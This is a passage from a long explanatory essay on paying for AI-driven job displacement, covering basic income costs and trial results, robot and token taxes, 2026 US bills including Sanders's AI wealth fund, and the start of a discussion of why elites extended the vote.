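A negative income tax pays people whose income is below a set level and taxes people above it, and it can leave everyone with the same income as a UBI. Suppose everyone gets a UBI of $12,000 a year and pays 30% tax on all earnings. Someone who earns $20,000 pays $6,000 in tax and ends up with $26,000. A negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 and takes back 30 cents for each dollar earned would pay that person $6,000, which also leaves them with $26,000. The practical difference is that a UBI arrives every month regardless of income, while a negative income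 tax depends on the government knowing what people earn, so someone who loses a job in March may have to wait for the money.

### What would it cost, and how much of a wage would it replace?

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost:

$1,000 × 12 × 260 million ≈ $3.1 trillion a year

That gross cost equals about 45% of federal spending in 2025. The net cost is lower, because many people would pay some or all of the money back in tax. Suppose a country has five adults and funds a UBI of $12,000 with a new 30% tax on earnings.

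| Earnings | Basic income | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| $40,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | −$6,000 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 | −$12,000 |

The government pays out $60,000, but only $18,000 of that moves from one person to another. Supporters tend to quote the net figure and opponents the gross one. The net figure better measures who gains and who loses. But the gross figure determines how high tax rates have to be, and a 30% tax on top of existing taxes gives people less reason to work.

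This arithmetic depends on people having wages to tax. If the two highest earners in the table lose their jobs to AI, total wages fall from $200,000 to $60,000 and the tax raises only $18,000, less than a third of what the UBI costs. The rest would have to come from whoever owns the AI, or from some other tax.

The payment is also small compared with most wages. The typical full-time American worker earned about $62,000 in 2025, so $12,000 would replace less than a fifth of that. It is below the official poverty line for a single person and about 80% of full-time pay at the federal minimum wage. A cleaner earning that minimum would be only a little worse off after losing the job, but an accountant would lose most of their income and might lose their house. In Jacobs's survey, the lowest offer for giving up work was 60% of salary, and a UBI of this size would be far below that for most people.

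Paying every adult $62,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, more than half of US output in 2025. If AI tripled output, the same payment would take less than a fifth of output. So the US can't afford a basic income that fully replaces wages today, but it might be able to in an economy where AI had made one necessary.

### What have the trials found?

Most of the trials set out to learn whether people work less when they get money for nothing.

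| Place | Who got the money | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults under 41 | $1,000 a month for three years | Employment down 4.1 percentage points |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | 6 more days of work in a year |
| Rural Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | $0.75 a day for 12 years | No change in total hours |
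| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly every resident | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Between none and a slight fall |

The American trial is the most informative for a rich country. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,000 recipients with 2,000 similar people who were randomly assigned to get $50 a month. The guaranteed income raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%. Near the end of the trial, 96% of participants were still answering the main survey.

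Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their partners reduced their hours by about as much. For every extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, leaving a net gain of about 72 cents. People spent most of the freed time on leisure. There was no significant increase in education or in new businesses, and recipients felt better about their lives only in the first year.

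The estimated fall in employment of 4.1 percentage points is less certain than it looks, because it combines two sources that give very different results. Surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, and employers' payroll records alone show 6.6. The payroll records miss gig work and some contractors.

Results from other American pilots vary so much that their average means little. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of them assigned the money at random and reported on employment. Their estimated effects on employment range from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 20, with an average rise of 0.8. But half of these pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and on average they lost track of 37% of participants. In the four largest, employment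 fell by 3.2 points on average. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, but they have a sound reason for giving the large trials more weight, since small samples are more likely to produce extreme results by chance.

Journalists who follow recipients describe effects that employment figures don't measure. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) covers pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. Eli Tan, a reporter who followed some of the recipients, thought small purchases had made a big difference to their year.

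Finland's €560 basic income, by contrast, replaced the minimum unemployment benefit, so people who stayed out of work were no richer than before, as *Removing Welfare Traps* explains. But they could keep the money if they found a job, and they no longer had to prove they were looking for one. *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* compared recipients with everyone else who had been on the same benefit. Recipients worked 78 days on average between November 2017 and October 2018, six more than the comparison group, according to VATT, the Finnish economic research institute that analysed the employment data. However, in early 2018 the government tightened the rules for people on unemployment benefits, which affected the two groups differently and may explain some of the gap.

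The Finnish recipients were also more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). That evidence is weaker, because most people invited to take the survey did not answer it. But it suggests that people were relieved to be free of the benefit office, even with no extra money.

In Germany, just over 100 people who lived alone got €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They did not work significantly less, though with so few recipients the trial could have missed a drop of an hour or two a week.

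Alaska's dividend has lasted for decades but is too small to live on. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study that found no effect on work and another that found a small one. In the second, a 10% rise in income reduced work by up to 1.5% among men and 1.8% among married women.

The Kenyan trial is the closest to a real UBI, because whole villages get the money and expect it for 12 years. The charity GiveDirectly makes the payments, and two of the researchers are unpaid directors of it. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that after about two years, people worked as many hours as those in villages without payments but had moved from farm labour for others to working for themselves. The villages had 25% more non-farm businesses, and the profits of these businesses nearly doubled. People in villages promised the same payments for only two years started fewer businesses,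 so short trials may miss what people would do with a permanent income. The results may not apply to a dismissed insurance clerk in Ohio, who is in a very different position from a Kenyan villager who lacks the money to open a shop.

Everyone in these trials lived in an economy that still had jobs. Those who worked less chose to, and could go back to working more. The trials therefore provide little evidence about life after general displacement, when people would have the payment and no prospect of adding a wage to it. Except in Alaska, the payments also had an end date. Outside donors or a national budget funded most of the trials, so those trials didn't test what happens when the same people receive a UBI and pay the taxes for it.

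The fall in work would also matter less if jobs were scarce, because an unemployed person could take the job of anyone who quit, whereas the work would go undone if employers were short of staff.

### Would workers be able to hold out for more?

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who has defended UBI since the 1980s, argues that it would let people refuse bad jobs and accept badly paid ones they liked or could learn from. An employer with dull or dirty work would have to pay more or improve the job, while a small theatre might pay less and still find staff.

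Without competition from software, the translator who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere got $70. If a UBI lets the translator bargain as if the fallback were $50, the surplus shrinks from $60 to $50, and the wage formula gives a wage of $75.

That is the most favourable case, and it fits an unemployment benefit better than a UBI. A benefit stops when the translator takes the job, but a UBI does not. If the UBI is worth *b* dollars an hour, *w* is the wage and *f* is pay elsewhere, the translator gains from a deal:

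(*w* + *b*) − (*f* + *b*) = *w* − *f*

The payment cancels out, and the wage stays at $70.

A UBI can still raise the wage if an extra dollar matters more to people who have less money, because the worker then has less to fear if pay talks break down. Economists often model this by using the logarithm of the worker's income rather than the income itself. On that assumption, a UBI worth $10 an hour raises the wage of the translator with a $40 fallback by only about 50 cents. If the translator could earn just $5 elsewhere, the same UBI raises the wage by nearly $6, from about $34 to $40. A UBI would therefore raise wages most for people with hardly any other options, and partial displacement might put more people in that position.

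The American trial is a rough test of Van Parijs's argument, and the result is discouraging. Recipients who had jobs earned 13 cents an hour less than the comparison group, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients also didn't have better hours, benefits or treatment at work. They did become choosier or less hurried about finding work. Their spells without a job averaged 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and although more of them applied for work, they sent fewer applications.

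But employers of low-paid workers usually offer every applicant the same rate, and none would raise it just because one applicant in thousands had an extra $1,000 a month. To test the effect fairly, researchers would have to give a basic income to nearly everyone in a local labour market. In Kenya, where GiveDirectly did this, wages for hired farm and construction workers rose. The lowest wage at which villagers said they would accept a public-works job also rose, but by much less. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that wages rose mainly because more businesses wanted workers. So nobody has yet shown that a UBI raises wages by letting people hold out for better pay.

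A basic income might do more for workers who bargain together. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright saw it as a strike fund that no employer could exhaust. A payment of $12,000 a year comes to $48 for each working day, and the claims office staff would get it during a strike without paying dues. It would not replace the $200 a day each would lose in wages, but it would buy food and cover some of the rent, so they could stay out longer. However, a longer strike only helps if the employer loses money, and this one cost the insurer nothing once AI could do 60% of the work.

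### Why some unions are against it

Critics on the left fear that employers would use a UBI to pay less, since staff could live on a lower wage. There is a precedent in England, where from 1795 many parishes topped up farm labourers' pay according to the price of bread. Contemporaries complained that farmers cut wages because the parish would make up the difference. But those top-ups shrank when wages rose, so labourers had little reason to ask for more. A UBI stays the same whatever the wage, and it should push pay up by making people slightly less keen to work. Van Parijs himself, however, expects pay to fall in jobs that people enjoy. The American trial does not settle the question, because its estimate is also compatible with a fall of roughly 80 cents an hour.

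Some unions have other reasons to doubt basic income. In 2018 Reiner Hoffmann, then head of Germany's union federation, called it a *Stilllegungsprämie*, a premium a government pays to have something shut down. He argued that people need work for more than the money. Anna Coote and Edanur Yazici, writing in 2019 for the global union federation Public Services International, argued that the money would do more good if governments spent it on public services. But Britain's TUC voted in 2016 for a benefit system based on a basic income, as long as it came with strong public services.

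A UBI could also set union members against each other. In the five-person country, the people earning $60,000 and $80,000 lose from the UBI, and many union members in skilled jobs earn that much. They might reasonably prefer better unemployment insurance, which would pay them more if they lost their jobs. In countries such as Finland and Belgium, unions help run that insurance. If a UBI replaced it, those unions could lose members, even though each worker would find it easier to refuse a bad job offer.

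Workers who can afford to quit because they have a basic income may leave a bad workplace. This can make it harder for their union to strike, because the colleagues who stay lose an ally and a strike needs people who intend to come back to their jobs.

### Why technology executives support it

Some people building AI have called for a UBI for years. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, helped fund the American trial. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and that he suggests taxing the companies concerned or raising capital gains tax. Elon Musk expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years and predicts a "universal high income". In May 2026 Altman said that fixed cash payments alone would not be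 enough, and proposed giving people a stake in AI itself.

One argument for a UBI is that businesses need customers. If jobs no longer give people money to spend, the futurist Martin Ford says, something else must, or demand will collapse. He makes the argument in an Al Jazeera report, which Mureithi (2026) summarises in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, written for a group that campaigns for basic income. The argument gives business owners as a group a reason to support a UBI, but it gives any single company a much weaker one, because that company would pay its full share of the tax and get back only a small part of the extra spending. Demand also need not collapse if owners and governments buy the output instead.

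Musk forecasts how much there will be to share. Even if he is right, that does not explain why the owners of the machines would share it. Amodei is more concrete, since he names a condition and a source of money, but he does not say how large the payment would be.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said that basic income deserves serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that it could cushion the disruption from AI, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026). The head of the federal employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear. If that forecast is right, helping workers change jobs would address the problem better than a permanent payment to everyone.

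The anthropologist Jason Hickel (2026) wants collective ownership of AI instead of a UBI. He argues that AI is built from everything humanity has published, and that a UBI would let a few owners keep it as private capital while workers lost "what little leverage" they have and lived on an income they did not control.

Supporters can answer that AI would take away workers' leverage with or without a UBI, and that people who can pay their rent are better placed to campaign for ownership. The two policies are also compatible, and Altman now favours something like both. But Hickel is right that a UBI is a weaker claim than a wage in one respect. An employer who stops paying wages loses the work, but a government can cut a UBI without losing anything directly. The people who depend on it would have no work to withhold, though they could still vote, protest or sue.

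### Keeping up with the economy

A UBI fixed in dollars also loses value as prices rise, even if nobody cuts it. Linking it to prices preserves its buying power, but recipients still fall further behind everyone else as the economy grows. Growiec and colleagues therefore consider linking it to total output or to the income from capital, which includes robots and the computers that run AI.

The choice matters most while AI is taking over. Suppose output per person is $100, of which $40 goes to owners of capital, and the UBI is $10. Then AI doubles output per person to $200, and capital's share rises to 90%, or $180. Prices also double, but the amounts below are in the original prices.

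| The UBI rises with | Its value afterwards | Share of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 | 2.5% |
| Prices | $10 | 5% |
| Output | $20 | 10% |
| Capital income | $45 | 22.5% |

In this example, wages fall from $60 to $20 per person, and only the last version makes up for much of that loss. Once capital receives nearly all income, output and capital income grow at about the same rate, so it no longer matters much which one the payment is tied to.

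A basic income funded from capital income would rise and fall with that income. Alaska's dividend changes from year to year, which people can cope with when it is a bonus on top of a wage. If it were their whole income, they could lose their homes in a bad year. A government could reduce the risk by basing the payment on average capital income over several years.

Growiec and colleagues also point out that a UBI by itself does not narrow the gap between rich and poor. If one person has $20,000 and another has $200,000, giving each $12,000 leaves them $180,000 apart, though the richer person now has under seven times as much instead of ten. If the government raised the money by taxing every adult $12,000, each would end up with what they had before. A tax on capital would narrow the gap, because a few people own most of the capital.

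In their model, a UBI tied to capital income and funded by taxing it is one of the few policies that still reduce income inequality after full automation. The model shows the direction of such effects but not their size, and it assumes that governments can collect the tax. Such a UBI would also give owners of capital a lasting reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits.

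## Who would pay: robot taxes, token taxes or public ownership of AI?

A basic income or a public jobs programme needs funding, and most rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. They usually tax income from capital at a lower rate, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines, tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. The table shows this for an imaginary country that taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%.

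| | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Tax revenue | Revenue as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | $60 | $40 | $32 | 32% |
| Partial displacement | $112 | $62 | $50 | $34.80 | 31% |
| Near-general displacement | $200 | $20 | $180 | $44 | 22% |

Revenue rises even in the last row, because output has doubled. But workers' after-tax pay falls from $36 to $12, and the $12 of extra revenue would cover only half of the $24 they lose. The government would have to tax capital more heavily or leave workers poorer.

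Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimated how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union. In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If governments expand health care and education as fast as people want, the budget deficit widens by nearly 1% of output at current tax rates. If they freeze those services, the deficit shrinks by about 1.5%. Services could grow by 7.3% without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%, which would require higher taxes or cuts elsewhere.

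This model assumes that everyone keeps a job, so it leaves out the cost of supporting the unemployed. It also assumes that pensions and benefits grow as fast as the economy. Governments that let them rise only with prices or wages would save more than enough to close the gap, at the expense of people who live on benefits.

### When does it make sense to tax machines?

In 2017, Bill Gates proposed a robot tax to replace the taxes that displaced workers no longer pay. Economists have mostly opposed such taxes because of a theorem Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It implies that a government should tax what people earn and consume, not the things businesses use in production.

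Suppose a job costs an employer $100 a day if a worker does it and $90 if a machine does, and the worker could earn $100 a day elsewhere. A 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $108, so the employer keeps the worker. The government collects nothing, and the country loses the $10 a day that the machine would have saved. Without the tax, the government could have taken part of that saving and spent it on anyone who lost out.

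The example changes if the worker would earn less elsewhere. If the job paid the 35% premium that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for automated jobs, the worker's next job would pay about $74 a day. Using a $90 machine to free a worker whose time is worth $74 would waste $16 a day, and the tax would prevent that.

The theorem also depends on a government being able to tax each kind of worker at a different rate. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) studies what happens when it can't, because income tax depends on what people earn, not on their occupation. If the government is generous to clerks on low pay, an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn as little as a clerk and get the same help. A robot tax raises clerks' pre-tax pay relative to engineers', so the government needs to redistribute less.

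In Rebelo and colleagues' model of the US economy, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. The tax helps older workers who can no longer change occupation. Once those workers retire, it would only encourage young people to train for jobs that machines are taking. The researchers reject Gates's reason for the tax, because total revenue in their model rises with automation.

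Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, economists at MIT, worked from estimates of how robots had changed wages at each income level, without assuming which tasks robots do. They concluded that the tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). An earlier draft of their paper, *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022), had put it between 3.78% and 6.42%. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the method, but it is small in both versions. They also found that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then adds less to inequality.

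These rates come from research on industrial robots and routine work, so AI that displaced office workers much faster could justify higher ones. The research also assumes that governments redistribute through the income tax. Costinot and Werning considered governments that do this badly, and found that a large tax on machines might then be justified but would help very little. If AI displaced almost all workers, a robot tax would lose its main purpose, because there would be hardly any wages left to support. It would then be one of several ways to tax the machines' owners.

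A robot tax also requires a legal definition of a robot, and one that covers factory arms will miss software. Governments could avoid the problem by removing existing tax advantages for machines. South Korea reduced its tax incentives for automation, a change some people call the first robot tax. Gates argued again in 2026 that the American tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reports. Lower payroll taxes would also weaken that incentive, but they would reduce government revenue just as the tax base was shrinking.

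### Could both winners and losers gain?

AI raises total output, so in principle those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) worked out what taxes this would take. In their model, pay falls for workers whom AI can replace, such as translators, and rises fastest for people who help build AI, such as software engineers. Pay for other workers, such as nurses, grows in line with the economy.

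How much the government must tax engineers depends on what it promises translators. The figures below are invented to show the pattern and assume equal numbers of translators and engineers.

| Stage | Translator's pay | Engineer's pay | Tax that keeps translators at $50 | Tax that splits the gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50 | $50 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | $40 | $70 | 14% | 21% |
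| Middle | $30 | $120 | 17% | 38% |
| Late | $25 | $300 | 8% | 46% |

If the government promises only that translators will not end up worse off, the tax rate it needs rises at first and then falls, because engineers' pay grows faster than translators' losses. It could therefore keep that promise with a lower and lower rate while inequality grew enormously. If it promises an equal share of the gains instead, the rate keeps rising.

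Jackson and Kanik also considered a case in which a single company controls AI and profits from it. At first, those profits are too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so the government has to tax well-paid workers too. Later, the profits alone are large enough. This is a problem for plans that rely only on AI companies' profits, because wages could fall years before there was much profit to tax.

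The model assumes that people work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them, so it understates the harm high tax rates would do. It also assumes that building AI always takes human labour. If AI could build its successors without people, there would be no highly paid engineers to tax, and the money would have to come from owners.

### How would a token tax work?

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI, measured in tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting it as a percentage of each sale. With a 10% tax, a company that sells $1 of tokens to a customer in Greece would pay the Greek government 10 cents, even if the data centre was in Texas. The cloud company that runs the model would record its use and report the tax due.

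AI companies count tokens to bill their customers, but outsiders can't easily check the count. The same sentence can take a different number of tokens in another language or another model. A company could also under-report the count, bill for an expensive model while running a cheap one, or hide the tokens a model uses while working towards an answer. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax would use a standard figure for each type of model, much as Norway has done with its oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself, which is more intrusive. The first two methods aren't ready, so for now a token tax would need these inspections.

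A company can also avoid buying tokens by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Governments could look for such companies by keeping a register of advanced chips. Taxing computation might be easier to audit, but a company that halved the computation needed for a task would also halve its tax, even if its AI replaced just as many workers.

A percentage tax on token sales has a similar weakness. If competition cut the price of AI by 90% and customers used five times as much, the tax would raise half as much money while AI did five times the work. Much of the gain would go to employers who used AI to cut their wage bills, and the tax would not apply directly to those savings.

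Irwin and colleagues would charge a token tax only to final consumers and exempt sales to businesses, which fits Diamond and Mirrlees's advice not to tax inputs. But an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax. Taxing business use would make the insurer pay, but it would also raise costs for a hospital that used AI to help its nurses.

Even a tax on business use would do little for workers' bargaining power at the rates under discussion. Suppose the translation agency's software uses $5 of tokens an hour. A 3% tax would cost the agency 15 cents an hour. If the agency and the translator split the surplus equally, the tax would add less than 8 cents to the translator's hourly wage. At that rate, a token tax would raise money but hardly affect an employer's decision to automate.

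Critics say that even a modest tax would discourage innovation and drive AI companies abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) found that a simulated tax on AI shrank its own tax base, but that higher rates always raised more revenue. But the simulation caps the damage the tax can do in each period, so it doesn't rule out that a high enough rate would raise less. Irwin and colleagues would exempt smaller companies and phase the tax in only once AI profits were very large, though they want governments to pass the law well before then.

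### The House bill: 2% of tokens or 3% of revenue

Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 6 August. It would fund the public jobs programme in housing, infrastructure and care. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens their models process or 3% of their revenue from AI, whichever is greater. Both rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%.

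Using two measures makes avoidance harder. A company could reduce its taxable revenue by including AI free with other software, but it would still owe tax on the market value of the tokens. The token measure raises more when that value is over one and a half times the company's AI revenue. Sales between related companies would also count as revenue. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that ran an open-weight model itself would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. That would be hard to enforce, because the company could say it used the model for something else.

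The tax would raise little at first. On $100 billion of AI revenue, it would yield:

3% × $100 billion = $3 billion a year

That $3 billion is about $9 for each American, or enough to employ 75,000 people at $40,000 each. Employing ten million people would cost $400 billion, four times the AI companies' revenue in this example. A 3% tax would raise that much only if their sales exceeded $13 trillion.

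Supporters see the tax as a form of insurance and consider its low yield reasonable. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backs the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if forecasts of mass job losses are wrong, and that the country will need it if they are right. This is a good argument for having the tax ready, but AI revenue would have to grow many times over, or the rates rise very steeply, before it could pay for mass employment.

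If a banking crisis pushed unemployment past the 5% trigger, AI companies would pay more for job losses they had not caused. The trigger would also miss most hidden unemployment. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, the measure covers the officially unemployed and people who have stopped looking because they think there is no work for them. That second group is fewer than one in ten of the people who want a job but aren't officially counted as unemployed.

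Some people who would pay such a tax support it. Osmonbekov reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI use and called it a "reasonable solution" even though it would cost him money. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on the tokens it uses.

### Other ways to tax AI

Other Democrats have proposed taxes on different parts of the industry. Senator Ron Wyden would change the tax treatment of data centres and add an excise tax, with some of the money going to displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Brian Schatz planned a tax on AI companies' revenue that they could not deduct from other taxes, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). A second Schatz bill would trigger an automatic government response if unemployment stayed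 above 5.5% for two quarters.

Electricity is easier to measure than tokens because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But a meter can't show whether a data centre is running AI or storing photographs, and companies may build their next data centre where electricity is untaxed. An electricity tax also rewards efficiency, which helps the power grid but makes electricity use a poor measure of how many people AI has replaced.

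A broader approach is to tax the owners' wealth. US law taxes wages as people earn them, but it taxes a rise in the value of shares only when the owner sells. A founder whose stake in an AI company grows by $1 billion owes nothing on that gain while holding the shares. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) argues that reforms to this system could become much more important if AI concentrates wealth further. A tax on owners' wealth needs no definition of AI, and it would also reach the owners of companies that profit from using AI. But a founder might have to sell shares to pay it, and officials would have to value companies that are not on the stock market.

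### Sanders's plan for half of the AI companies

A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or public services. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create one by making each large AI company give the Treasury enough new shares to own half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%.

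The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, as Fortune (2026) reported. Each year Congress could spend 5% of its value:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American

That is more than a hundred times the House bill's yield in the earlier example, but only a twelfth of a basic income of $1,000 a month. It is also not guaranteed, because Congress would have to approve the spending every year and could choose health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

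The cash would be hard to find at first. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The Treasury would own only half the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the government to receive $350 billion. Sanders accepts that many of them do not make a profit yet.

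The $7 trillion could also shrink. If AI shares lost half their value, the yearly payment would drop to about $500 per person. The bill would base payments on the fund's average value over only one year, which would do little to soften a crash. Investors might also pay less for the shares because the government owned half of each company. The fund would hold a single industry and could not sell its shares, whereas Norway's oil fund spreads its money across thousands of companies worldwide.

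The bill would also make companies give the Treasury a matching share for every new one they issued later, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose a company worth $100 million, half of it owned by the government, raises $10 million from an investor. If the investor gets shares worth the full $10 million, the matching shares move $5 million from the other private owners to the government. This would make raising money much more expensive for an industry that needs a lot of it to build data centres.

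### Control as well as income

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and put directors on company boards. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to confirm them. One member would represent labour. Shareholders could not sue the directors for putting workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit.

Sanders wants this power so that the public can stop AI developments that would harm people, including decisions that would destroy many jobs. Half the votes would normally be enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The commission's power over jobs would also be limited, because insurers and hospitals decide whether to replace their own staff. If an American company refused to sell them a model, they could switch to an open-weight or foreign one.

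The stake would pay more if AI companies made more money, including by replacing workers. It could therefore work as insurance for wage earners without a rule tying payments to unemployment. But it would also give the government a financial reason to welcome the job losses that the commission was supposed to prevent.

The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) that the bill would create "an entirely new regulatory regime". The headline is wrong about the payment, which would be about $1,000 a year. The objection is fair, though, because companies would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from their other businesses. Google, for example, would have to split AI from its search engine. Critics quoted by the news service The Center Square say American companies would fall behind foreign rivals and move abroad.

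Under the bill, an AI company that moved its legal home abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. But these rules would not stop an engineer from starting a new company in London or Toronto, or an investor from putting money there.

Supporters reply that AI companies built their models from writing, art and code that the public produced, so the public is entitled to a share. They also point out that 67 countries and six American states already have such funds. But most of the best-known funds, such as Alaska's, save money from oil or other natural resources, which is politically easier than taking half of existing companies. And if people are owed a share because they produced the training data, it is hard to explain why only Americans should receive the money,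 since people all over the world produced it.

### Milder forms of public ownership

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders wants to go further and give the public the power to refuse. Donald Trump has also spoken of giving Americans pieces of AI companies, and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an AI dividend. A dividend gives people income but not, in itself, a vote on what the companies do.

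Sam Altman outlined a more gradual transfer in 2021, in which large companies would give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. At that rate it would take about 27 years for the public to own half of a company, so investors would have time to adjust. But if AI displaced most workers within ten years, the fund would own only about 22% of the companies by then.

For an economy in which AI can do all essential work, Growiec and colleagues favour public ownership or taxes on capital over taxes on AI use. They expect most income to go eventually to the owners of computers and robots, because this hardware would be scarcer than the software. A fund that owned only the makers of AI models might therefore hold the wrong assets. Sanders's bill avoids this by including data centres, chips and robots.

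Another proposal is universal basic capital, which would give each person capital of their own. A future government might find it harder to take back property that people owned than to cut a yearly payment. But people who urgently needed cash would sell first, and ownership could become concentrated again unless the law restricted sales.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no large AI company to tax or part-own. If foreigners own the machines that replace a country's workers, much of the income from those machines goes abroad. Bastani and colleagues found that foreign ownership can widen European deficits even if governments freeze public services, because owners abroad do not pay Europe's consumption taxes and may not pay its capital taxes.

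A token tax suits these countries better than a wealth fund because it applies where people use AI. The main obstacle is political. The United States threatened European countries with tariffs when they taxed the local sales of large technology companies. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that countries introduce token taxes together, since the whole European Union is harder to punish than one small member. A country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies through its own wealth fund, but it would have to find the money first and would get few shareholder votes.

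### Where the bills stand

Sanders introduced the wealth fund bill, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. The House bill, H.R. 10044, went to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Ro Khanna became its fourth sponsor in August. Neither bill has had a vote. Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

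Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the 60 votes that most laws need to overcome a filibuster. A token tax would fit this procedure fairly well. Sanders's commission and the forced break-up of companies probably would not, because reconciliation excludes measures whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

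## Can people win redistribution once their labour is not needed?

Taxing AI or sharing its ownership requires a government willing to keep moving money from owners to people whose work is no longer needed. Pessimists doubt any government would do so for long. They argue that elites shared wealth and votes in the past because they needed ordinary people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI and robots can do the work, fight the wars and generate the tax revenue, elites lose that reason to share.

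The premise that AI will displace workers generally, including soldiers and police, is a forecast nobody can check yet. But history offers some evidence on the political questions of why elites share and what they do when they no longer need people.

### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, European governments that answered only to the rich gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the governments did this to avoid revolution.

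In their model, a rich minority holds all political power, but the poor, a fraction *λ* of the population, can revolt. A revolt always succeeds. It destroys a share *μ* of the country's output, and the poor divide the rest, so each of them gets:

(1 − *μ*)/*λ* × average income

Here *μ* is the share destroyed, as in Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*. *λ* comes from the 2000 paper, which instead defines *μ* as the share that survives.

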